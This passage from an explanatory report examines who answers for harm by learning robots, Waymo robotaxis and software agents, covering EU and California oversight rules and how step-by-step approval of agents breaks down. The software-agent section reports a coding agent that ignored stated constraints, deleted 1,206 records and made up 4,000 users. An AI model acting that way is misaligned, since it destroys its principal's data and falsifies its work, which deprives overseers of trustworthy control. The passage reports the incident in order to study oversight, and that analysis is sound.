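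These labels could mislead an overseer. "Machine learning" usually means a machine learned before its release, and it may have learned nothing since. If the warehouse company told her the robot "uses machine learning", she might assume it had learned from last month's near miss and watch it less closely. The Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle on the test track had also trusted their car too much. The company would help her more by telling her which mistakes the latest version has corrected and how the corrections were checked.

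The label may also backfire after an accident. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) found that consumers were less forgiving of a company's failure if its algorithm used machine learning, which the researchers connect with the tendency to see such algorithms as more humanlike. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other results, since people can expect a learning machine to improve and still be angrier when it harms someone.

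### One fix and one fault for a whole fleet

When a human driver learns to recognise a closed lane, only that driver improves, whereas a company that corrects its driving software can improve thousands of cars within days, including cars that have never encountered a closed lane. But those cars also all had the fault before the correction. If a manufacturer has sold 3,000 pallet robots with the same classifier, all of them may overlook people bending down.

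This affects who is to blame for the second accident. The manufacturer might reasonably say that it could not have foreseen the first broken foot, but once it has heard about it, it can foresee the same injury elsewhere. It should warn its other customers and stop the robots from lowering pallets near people until it has a fix. The same applies to the warehouse company, which knows that its remaining robots run the same software. The responsibility gap that Matthias describes is therefore much harder to find when a robot repeats a mistake.

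Waymo's robotaxis are an example of both the fix and the fault. Waymo describes the early incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. Rivers (2026) reports the later incidents in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, using the company's recall documents.

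| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars dealt with closures. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. |
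| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software on all its driverless cars. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes. |
| 9 November | Cars were involved in another three. |
| 11 November | California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. |
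| 19 November | Waymo filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles, without a finished remedy. |

In its recall report of 2 July, Waymo estimated that all the recalled vehicles had the defect. The software had failed to recognise construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The update was meant to correct both problems and to slow the car when it detected a possible construction zone. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents that led to the November recall, but construction workers on a freeway have little protection from a fast-moving car.

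Two incidents came shortly before the ban. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Kelety reports that the next day, another Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV called the driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the agency stressed that the November incidents happened after Waymo took corrective action over those in May.

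Waymo has to show the California DMV that it has corrected the faults before its cars can return to the state's freeways. The agency expects evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and will review it before deciding. The condition, as CBS News describes it, includes no fixed test or number of miles. Waymo has also suspended freeway trips in other states, and says it will continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Those tests could show whether a new version recognises closed lanes, but they rely on the specialists to take over in time when it doesn't.

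Waymo tried to learn from the seven incidents in May. Its field safety committee met the day after, and the whole fleet had new software six weeks later. But a fix can work in the situations engineers have studied and fail in slightly different ones, and a robot's corrections may have the same limit. A completed update shows only that the company changed the software, so the regulator was right to ask for evidence that the cars now behave differently.

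The same problem arose with school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus, then set off while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had updated the software on all the affected cars by the time it filed the report. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the remedy.

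This does not mean that the cars are worse than human drivers overall. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, based on the newspaper's analysis of federal data. But a fleet can become safer on average while one fault persists. The average matters to passengers deciding whether to take a robotaxi, while road crews need to know whether the cars will detect their cones.

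### "Self-evolving behaviour" in EU law

A regulator can also require a manufacturer to think about learning before the first accident. The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy.

The maker of such a machine must assess the hazards it presents on delivery. The maker must also assess hazards that could arise later as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way, as far as it can foresee them when it puts the machine on the market. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and area of movement, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The system must also allow data about safety-related decisions to be recorded, which would help an investigator find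 out what the software did before an accident.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", which has two main readings. The narrow reading covers only machines that continue to learn after release, while the broad reading also covers machines whose behaviour came from training, even if they no longer change. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours the broad reading, arguing that the danger comes from behaviour that nobody wrote down and that may be unpredictable in new situations, whenever the learning took place. Most machine-learning systems stop learning before release, so the rules would cover far more machines under the broad reading.

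Intertek would probably gain business from the broad reading, since more machines would need testing, but its argument about risk is reasonable because the pallet robot could misjudge a bay whether or not it was still learning. The Regulation's wording gives some support to the narrow reading. A duty to foresee how behaviour will evolve after sale makes little sense for a machine that cannot change. The Regulation also refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and the word "self-evolving" would add little if it applied to every trained model.

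The dispute affects whether the manufacturer can certify the warehouse robot by itself. The manufacturer must involve an independent body if self-evolving software based on machine learning performs a safety function, such as stopping a pallet from coming down on a person. On the broad reading, this requirement would apply to the trained robot even if its classifier never changed after delivery, whereas on the narrow reading it would apply only if the classifier kept learning. It is less clear whether the requirement would apply to a robot that receives a tested update every month, because its behaviour changes over time but the manufacturer makes each change.

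A maker can't predict everything a robot will learn, but it can foresee some of the ways learning goes wrong. For example, operators in a hurry may mark near misses as successes. The maker could set a minimum distance from people that learning can't change, or reject any new version that does worse than the old one in tests with dummies. These precautions could also help the maker in court, since the EU's product liability rules take into account a product's ability to keep learning.

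### Whether improving counts as taking responsibility

If the pallet robot learns from the accident and never lowers a load onto anyone again, one could argue that it has taken responsibility for its mistake. When we ask a careless colleague to take responsibility, we often want a change in behaviour more than an apology. Lauwaert and Oimann point out that preventing a repetition is one reason we hold people responsible, and a retrained robot may prevent it more reliably than a remorseful driver would. Someone who cares only about future injuries may see no reason to ask for anything else.

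The opposing answer is that the robot has only become better at its task. To take responsibility, a person has to recognise the act as her own, acknowledge it to whoever she hurt and accept the consequences. The robot does none of this. Its training software would adjust the model in the same way for a broken foot as for a torn wrapper, unless somebody had given the injury more weight. The improvement also depended on people, who decided which records to keep, what to count as a success and when to release the new version.

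The second answer is more convincing because the injured worker still has a claim to an explanation and a remedy, which no improvement to the robot can satisfy. Similarly, Kiener's lorry driver would owe the child's parents an answer even if he never had another accident.

The first answer is right that an apology can be incomplete. A manufacturer that pays the worker, apologises and keeps selling the same classifier has not taken full responsibility. It should also find out why the robot misjudged the bay, correct the fault in every robot that shares it, and show that the correction works. If the overseer had reported near misses in that bay before the accident, the manufacturer should explain to her why nobody used her reports to retrain the robot.

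## How supervision of robots and driverless vehicles is organised at work

How an employer organises the work affects whether anyone uses an overseer's near-miss reports and how likely she is to stop the next pallet. For any arrangement, it helps to ask who watches the machine, what that person can see and stop, how many machines she covers, and who is held responsible after an accident. Factories dealt with many of these problems decades ago, mostly by not relying on a person to watch the machine.

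### Factory robots behind a fence

Most factory robots are arms that weld, paint or lift parts inside a fenced area called a cell. If someone opens the gate, a switch on it stops the robot. Where workers have to pass parts in and out, a light curtain or laser scanner stops the robot when anyone comes too close. Because these stops are automatic, the emergency stop buttons around the cell are only a back-up, and one operator can look after several cells without watching any of them constantly.

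Engineers calculate how far away a robot's scanner must detect an approaching person, commonly assuming that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If the scanner and brakes take half a second to stop the robot, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the scanner must detect them at least that far from the danger, plus a margin for their reach. An overseer who takes two seconds to notice the person and press a button would have to start reacting when the person was at least 3.2 metres away, even if the robot then stopped instantly.

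The main international standard for these robots is ISO 10218, last revised in 2025. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer and Part 2 is for the integrator who builds the cell. The revision specifies how reliable the safety functions must be and adds cybersecurity requirements. It also incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people, and replaces the term "collaborative robots" with "collaborative applications". An arm that can bump into someone safely is dangerous if its gripper is holding a knife, so the integrator has to assess the whole job.

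These safeguards protect people who stay outside the fence. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, warns that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing, set-up or adjustment, when a worker may be within the robot's reach. A robot that looks switched off may be waiting for a signal, and freeing a jammed part can send that signal. A colleague outside may also restart the line without knowing that someone is inside.

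A technician programming a robot arm often has to stand near it while it has power. The standard normally limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second during this work, and the technician holds a three-position switch that lets the arm move only while she presses it halfway. The arm stops if she lets go or squeezes hard, since a frightened person might do either. While she is inside the robot's work area, nobody at another control panel should be able to start the robot.

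For most repairs, US rules require workers to cut the machine's power and lock it off. Each worker puts a personal padlock on the power switch and keeps the key. The workers also release or block any stored energy, such as compressed air or a raised arm, and check that the machine won't start. Pressing the emergency stop is not enough, because it interrupts the controls without isolating the power. Workers in a hurry are tempted to skip the lockout because it takes time and fault-finding sometimes needs the power on.

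In June 2016 Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker at the car-parts maker Ajin USA in Alabama, went into a robot cell with colleagues to deal with a sensor fault. Nobody had locked out the power. The robot started and crushed her, and she died of her injuries. The company pleaded guilty in 2020 to wilfully breaking the lockout rule, and a court ordered it to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million in restitution.

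Such deaths are rare. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 over 26 years, 83% of them involving stationary robots. Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents among the severe injuries that employers reported to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. Neither count shows which kind is more dangerous per hour of work, because factories had used far more stationary robots for far longer.

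### The supervisory function for mobile robots

A robot that drives around a warehouse can be fenced off only if the company closes the aisles. The EU's Machinery Regulation therefore lets the manufacturer use an enclosed area, devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. Section 3.2.4 of its Annex III also introduces a "supervisory function", a remote link through which a supervisor receives information from the machine and gives it a few orders without having to watch it all the time.

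The information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating and moving, and whether it is safely positioned. The link must also alert her to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require her to intervene. If the Regulation requires a supervisory function, the machine must not be able to run while that function is inactive.

The supervisor may give only three orders: stop, start, and move to a safe position and state. The system must accept them only when she can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or on camera, and when its protective devices are working. She can't steer the machine through this link or tell it to ignore its scanner. The machine must also carry out its safety functions by itself, even when she has given the order.

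The pallet overseer's screen might not meet these requirements. If it shows six small icons on a floor plan, she cannot see any of the bays. Cameras would help, but the duty to alert her is harder to fulfil because the robot would not have detected its own mistake. The manufacturer would need a second sensor that checks the bay independently, such as a scanner at floor level, and that sensor could also stop the robot directly, without waiting for her.

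The section sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. It binds the manufacturer, who cannot know whether a customer will later assign six robots or sixty to one supervisor. A manufacturer could state a maximum in the instructions, based on how often the robots raise an alert, which would at least make it harder for an employer to claim ignorance.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

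The EU's AI Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which supplies a high-risk AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a warehouse company bought a program that rates its overseers on how quickly they respond to the robots, the oversight duties of both would apply, because the Act lists evaluating workers' performance as a high-risk use.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The oversight must suit the danger, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person assigned to oversee the system must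 be able to do five things.

| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | What this means for a manager using the rating program |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly | She knows that it can't tell a slow answer from a difficult question |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | She has a reason to look beyond the score |
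| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a low score may reflect one bad shift |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output | She can throw out a rating |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar | She can switch it off without losing the shift rota |

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

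Article 26 covers what the deployer must do:

- use the system according to its instructions, and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities if it seems to pose a risk, and report serious incidents immediately;
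- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work;
- tell people when a system on the list of high-risk uses makes decisions about them or helps to make them;
- cooperate with the authorities.

Further duties apply to public bodies, police who use facial recognition on recordings, and deployers that must assess the effect on data protection.

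The words "authority" and "support" could matter most to an overseer. A manager lacks authority if she needs her director's permission to reject a rating, and lacks support if she has 200 ratings to check before lunch. The two articles address most of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues propose. However, Article 26 lets the deployer decide how to organise its resources and sets no figure for time or workload, so an inspector with only a checklist might find nothing wrong.

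### What the 2026 amendment changed

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products such as lifts and toys that need outside certification, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The delay may last longer for some systems. A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The warehouse company could buy an older rating program in 2029 and have none of the duties in Article 26, though data protection and employment law would still apply. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design of their systems stays the same.

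The amendment also softened a rule on training. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, a requirement that is easier to meet with an online course, even if staff forget what it taught.

The change for machinery is more fundamental. To avoid overlapping rules, legislators moved machines out of the group of products that must meet the AI Act's requirements directly. By 2 August 2028, the European Commission must write new rules under the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that studies occupational risks, describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without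 eliminating them, but adds that much depends on what the Commission writes.

Article 26 isn't on the list of provisions to carry over. The Machinery Regulation mainly binds manufacturers and sellers, so the new rules may require that a pallet robot be built so somebody can oversee it, without requiring the warehouse company to assign anyone competent to do so. The company would still have to assess risks and train its staff under the EU's general law on safety at work, but that law contains nothing about an overseer's authority to overrule an AI system. The company would therefore have an explicit duty to assign a competent person to oversee the program that rates its overseers, but no equivalent duty for the robots, even though they can injure people.

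The manufacturer may also dispute whether the robot's software is high-risk. An AI system can be classified as high-risk if it serves as a safety component. According to the amendment's preamble, a system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant only to improve performance or convenience. A manufacturer might argue that its classifier only helps the robot find free bays quickly and that a separate scanner protects people. That would be a good argument if the scanner could detect a worker bending down, but it shouldn't succeed if the classifier is the only safeguard against a pallet hitting a worker's foot.

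### When a warehouse robot asks for help

Many robots work without being watched until they meet a situation they can't handle, then send a request to a worker. Engineers call this exception handling. For example, Plus One Robotics sells a service in which a remote worker looks at a picture and shows a robot arm where to grip a parcel. She is in the loop while the arm waits for her answer, but may be out of it for the rest of the hour.

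A useful request gives the worker enough to decide without investigating. The pallet robot might send the following:

- its location and what it was about to do;
- why it stopped, such as "object in bay, not recognised";
- a live picture of the bay, the few seconds before it stopped, and the time of each image;
- the answers it can accept, including "send someone to look";
- what it will do if nobody replies.

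The last item matters most for safety. If the robot lowers the pallet after 30 seconds of silence, a worker who is too busy to respond approves the move by default. The robot should stay still until someone responds. A blocked aisle costs money, but the manager can see that cost and hire another person.

How many robots one worker can supervise depends on how often they need help and how long she takes to handle each request. Suppose each robot requests help at random, on average ten times per hour of work, and each request takes her about 40 seconds. A standard queueing model, which assumes that the time she spends per request varies widely, gives these averages.

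| Robots per worker | Share of her time spent answering | How long a request waits before she starts on it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 56% | 29 seconds |
| 12 | 92% | About 2 minutes |
| 18 | Almost 100% | Over 5 minutes |

Going from six robots to twelve makes each request wait about four times as long. If each of the twelve robots sent half as many requests, the wait would fall to about 42 seconds. A company that wants one worker to cover more robots therefore has a strong reason to reduce their requests, by improving the robots or by letting them act despite uncertainty.

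The responsible way to reduce a robot's requests for help is to handle each kind of case separately. A new kind of case starts at "always ask", where the robot stops and the worker decides. Once there are enough examples, the robot proposes an answer and waits for the worker to confirm it. If its proposals are nearly always right and a wrong one does little harm, that kind of case can move to "resolve and log", where the robot acts by itself and records what it did, and someone checks a sample of the records.

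We can estimate roughly how many examples are enough. If the robot has made n proposals of one kind and all were right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. After 300 correct proposals the rate could still be 1%, and it takes 3,000 to get the limit down to 0.1%. This might be enough for loose shrink-wrap but not for a possible person in the bay, which should stay permanently at "always ask" or, better, at "stop until the bay is empty".

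The rule depends on the worker's own answers being right and on future cases resembling past ones. If she sees the robot's proposal first, automation bias makes her agreement weak evidence that the robot is right. She should therefore answer some cases before seeing the proposal. If a software update makes the old record irrelevant, the affected cases should go back a stage until the new version has passed the same tests.

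Each move to "resolve and log" takes a decision away from the worker, so a named manager should approve it and record the evidence. If the robot later resolves a case badly, that manager can explain why the company stopped referring such cases to the worker. The worker shouldn't have to explain, because she had no part in the decision.

### Remote staff for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies use much the same method on public roads. Waymo's remote staff respond when a car sends a request for information, and the car can use or reject their advice, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). They don't watch particular cars. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

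Most driverless-vehicle companies say their remote staff can't steer, brake or accelerate the cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven of these companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, names Tesla as an exception because its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that at Waymo, only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car. After a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

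All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff step in, but Waymo's own figures put a limit on how much its staff can do. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars give over 400,000 rides a week, so there are less than two minutes of staff time per ride, even if nobody is ever idle. People therefore can't be secretly driving the cars for most of the journey. The figures don't show whether staff answer a question on almost every ride or on very few, which matters to a regulator who wants to know how much the cars depend on help.

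#### Staff abroad and a school bus in Austin

SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee on 4 February 2026 that some of the company's remote assistance workers are in the Philippines. His prepared statement had not mentioned remote staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of these workers are abroad. The workers abroad hold local rather than American driving licences.

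Markey's office objects to this arrangement, partly because signals take longer to travel to and from staff abroad. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for staff abroad and 150 for those in the United States. A car going 30 miles per hour travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds and 2 metres in 150. That would matter a great deal if the staff were steering, but it matters much less when the car has stopped to request guidance. The objection about licences is more convincing, since the staff have to interpret American road signs and rules.

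A mistake in Austin on 12 January 2026 suggests that neither is the main problem. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. According to the NTSB, the agent was in Novi, Michigan, not abroad. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

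All the companies had assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the car in Austin followed it. Its prompt also made a dangerous mistake too easy. A wrong "no" put children at risk, while a wrong "yes" would have caused only a short delay, yet either answer took a single word. Waymo could require a second person to confirm a "no", or have the car stay put while its cameras detect a stop arm. The second option depends on the car identifying the arm reliably, and if it could do that, it might not have needed a person's answer.

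The agent did not write the prompt or decide that one answer was enough, even though the agent's error is easy to blame, as Elish would expect. *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026) describes who makes such decisions at Waymo. Specialists in 12 safety methods report to a committee of senior leaders, which advises a board made up of the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and a co-chief executive. Waymo releases no software update without this review. It can therefore name the people who approved the version that the car in Austin was running, which many warehouses could not do for their own systems.

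### California's time limits and SB 1246

Regulators worry about remote staff most when a car blocks an ambulance. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars, and emergency workers who tried to reach driverless-car companies waited up to 53 minutes, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. Such delays could arise because a staffing level that works on an ordinary day fails when every car needs help at once. If 1,500 cars ask for help at the same time and each request takes two minutes, 70 people need about 43 minutes to handle them all.

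Since 1 July 2026, driverless-car companies in California have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, whether the calls come through the company's telephone line or the voice link in the car, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The person who answers must know the cars' situation and be able to immobilise a car, have it move as the official directs, or let the official move it. If officials send the company an electronic warning to keep out of an area, it has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. The notices of noncompliance for traffic violations took effect at the same time.

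Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, adds duties from 1 July 2028. Cortese, who wrote the bill, had wanted to limit the number of cars per remote worker. He told CBS News that if a car has no driver, the nearest human is a remote operator, and "we want those remote operators to be at the right ratio". An early version required one worker for every three passenger cars, and amendments recorded by the California Legislature loosened this to one for every five. That limit would still have required Waymo to have 600 people on duty for 3,000 cars, instead of 70.

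The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), no longer contains a ratio limit, although GovBuddy's own summary still describes one. The law instead requires companies to have enough staff to respond immediately whenever a car or an official requests support, and enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions they identify in their planning.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* argued against a fixed ratio because such a ratio ignores how often cars need help and treats advising a car like driving one. The queueing example supports the first point, since twelve robots that rarely need help can be easier to supervise than six that need it constantly. But a ratio is easy to check, while enforcing a duty to respond immediately depends on accurate records of how long cars and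 officials waited. Companies will have to give the state quarterly records of crashes, stranded cars and requests from emergency officials. The law doesn't clearly require them to report how often cars make routine requests for help, a figure they withheld from Markey.

The rule on staff abroad also became narrower. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California, but remote assistants, who only advise the car, may work anywhere. Waymo can therefore keep its assistants in the Philippines. According to the law's opening findings, people who provide "remote input" must also be in the country for safety, but the binding section doesn't require this.

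Companies must immediately send a technician who can move or tow a driverless car if it is stranded and blocks traffic or creates a hazard, or if an emergency official asks for one. Earlier versions of the bill required the technician to arrive within 10 or 20 minutes. The signed law instead has California's DMV publish guidelines on reasonable arrival times, which seems sensible because travel times in San Francisco and the Mojave Desert differ.

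Cities and counties can sue a company for up to $5,000 for each failure to meet its duties concerning technicians. They can also seek up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official has asked for a technician. These penalties don't cover the duty to have enough remote staff. The main check on that duty is that a company must certify its compliance before the DMV renews its permit or lets it expand. In every case the company, not the remote worker, answers to the authorities.

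### Comparing the arrangements

The table describes how the rules or the company intend each arrangement to work. Exception handling in warehouses varies in practice, so the warehouse row uses the description given above.

| Arrangement | Who watches | What they can see | What they can stop | Machines per person | Who answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot in normal use | Mostly nobody; gates and scanners do the work | The cell from outside | The robot, with an emergency stop | No general limit | Employer, integrator and manufacturer, each for its part |
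| Factory robot under repair | The worker doing the repair | The machine itself | The power, with a personal lock | Usually one | Employer, for the lockout procedure and training |
| Mobile robot under the Machinery Regulation | A remote supervisor, not all the time | The machine's operation and surroundings, plus alerts | The robot; she can also restart it or send it to safety | No limit | Manufacturer for the design, employer for the staffing |
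| High-risk software under Articles 14 and 26 | A person the deployer assigns | The output and whatever helps to interpret it | The system or any single result | No limit | Provider for the design, deployer for the use |
| Warehouse robot that asks for help | A worker who replies to requests | What the robot sends | The action in question | Depends on how often the robots ask | Employer, through the manager who approved the rules for asking |
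| Waymo robotaxi | Remote staff who reply to requests | What the car sends | Little directly; the incident team can move a stopped car | About 43 cars in the fleet for each person on duty | Waymo |

Only the repair worker has full control over the machine that could hurt her, because nobody else can restart it while her lock is on. A warehouse could copy this by installing a switch at each bay that keeps robots away until the person who pressed it releases it. This would suit a cleaner who needs ten minutes in the bay, but it would probably not have saved the worker who stepped in for two seconds to pick up a strap, because people also skip lockouts for quick jobs.

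## Who is responsible for software agents whose steps nobody checks

A software agent is an AI program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with access to live systems, such as a company's email or price list. It can't injure someone directly, as a robot can, but it can send thousands of customers the wrong message within hours. In one respect it is harder to watch than a robot, because each of its actions may look reasonable even when the overall result is bad.

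### Why step-by-step approval breaks down

Baum and colleagues illustrate the problem with a "secretary agent" that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It deals with dozens of items an hour.

She could insist on approving every action. If the agent took 40 actions an hour and she needed a minute for each, checking them would take 40 minutes of every hour, and she might as well answer the messages herself. If she checked faster, she would soon be approving actions without reading them.

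Careful checks of each step could also miss harm that builds up over many steps. Suppose the agent declines a student's request for a meeting because the slot is taken. Each refusal like this is reasonable, but students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already booked the slots, so by Friday most of the people the agent has turned away are students. Similarly, the agent may have a good reason each time it forwards an unpublished manuscript, but eventually half a dozen people have confidential work.

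A weekly summary would reveal both patterns too late, after the students had gone without supervision and six people had read the manuscript.

*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a similar problem in programming. An investor spent days building a prototype with a coding agent from Replit and wrote his main constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records and made up 4,000 users. Huang explains that people authorise a task, software controls apply to single operations, and the harm appears only in the outcome. A log could therefore contain dozens of approvals without showing what they would lead to.

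### Whom managers would hold responsible

Business leaders disagree about who should answer for software agents' mistakes. Researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and the firm GBK Collective surveyed more than 1,000 of them for Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report*. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that about a quarter named the employee using the agent, about a quarter that employee's manager, and about a quarter the company's risk team. About a tenth named the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

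These shares add up to nearly 100%, so each respondent seems to have picked one answer. This probably exaggerates the disagreement, because anyone who thought both the employee and her manager were responsible had to choose between them. Still, many companies seem not to have considered the question. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* reports that when Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, asks senior executives about it, they most often say they have never thought about it.

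In the same survey, 48% of managers said they have AI do work that a person must approve before it takes effect. Another 35% use AI only for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it work autonomously with monitoring or spot checks. These figures make human control look common, but they don't show how carefully people check. In *‘The amazement is kind of wearing off a little bit’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Korst points to research on when reviewers stop examining an AI's work and simply sign it off, known as "cognitive surrender".

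IT executives seem surer that they will be blamed. UAI Notícias' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) reports a survey of 1,001 such executives at large American companies. Three in four expected IT leaders to be held responsible if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer, more than twice the share who expected the vendor to be. Yet six in ten agreed that their IT department had never formally approved most of the agents in use. Workato, which commissioned the survey, sells software for controlling agents and so benefits from such worries. If the answers are roughly right, though, an IT director could end up in a moral crumple zone like the overseer's.

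### Rules set in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge do most of her oversight before the agent starts, by writing a four-part "normative agenda".

| Part of the agenda | What it sets out | What the head of the research group might write |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should achieve, and what comes first when aims conflict | Reply promptly, but put student supervision before press interviews |
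| Limits | Which actions, data and contacts the agent may use | Never send an unpublished manuscript outside the group |
| Considerations | Reasons to weigh when no rule settles the case | I am responsible for my students' progress and my colleagues' confidential work |
| Points of escalation | When the agent must stop and ask | Ask me before declining the same student twice in a month |

The agent then works by itself within this agenda. Afterwards she inspects its actions for patterns and revises the agenda for the next round. She might do a short inspection every day and a longer one every few months, or whenever her job changes. People affected by the agent, such as her students, should also be able to object to what it did.

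She doesn't have to think of every rule at the start. Many come with her job, such as the university's policy on confidentiality. She can discover others by inspecting what the agent has done. For example, she may not realize she believes students come first until she sees how many of them the agent has turned away.

The agenda contains reasons as well as rules because rules have exceptions that nobody can list in full. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but it should make an exception for a journalist who is a long-standing collaborator of the group. An agent given only the rule would send her a form refusal.

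For this to work, the software has to preserve the reasons and their exceptions, keep records that a person can read, and take up revisions quickly. Baum and colleagues think current agents probably do not meet these demands. They cite research in which language models did well on tidy ethical examples but struggled to pick out the morally important details in cluttered ones. They conclude that organisations should postpone using high-risk agents if this assessment is right and if those agents can't be overseen effectively without such an agenda. Many companies that favour setting rules in advance may be reluctant to accept that delay.

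### Four kinds of failure

The proposal also helps work out who is responsible when something goes wrong. Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, and the table shows how each applies to the secretary agent.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda leaves out something that the person in charge should have protected | She never wrote that student supervision has priority | The person in charge |
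| Translation | The software does not turn the agenda into a form the agent can use | She revised the priority, but the revision never reached the agent | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent acts against an agenda that it has | It forwards a manuscript despite the ban | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's actions with the agenda | The refusals pile up for months unnoticed | The person in charge if she skipped the check, the provider if the records were unreadable |

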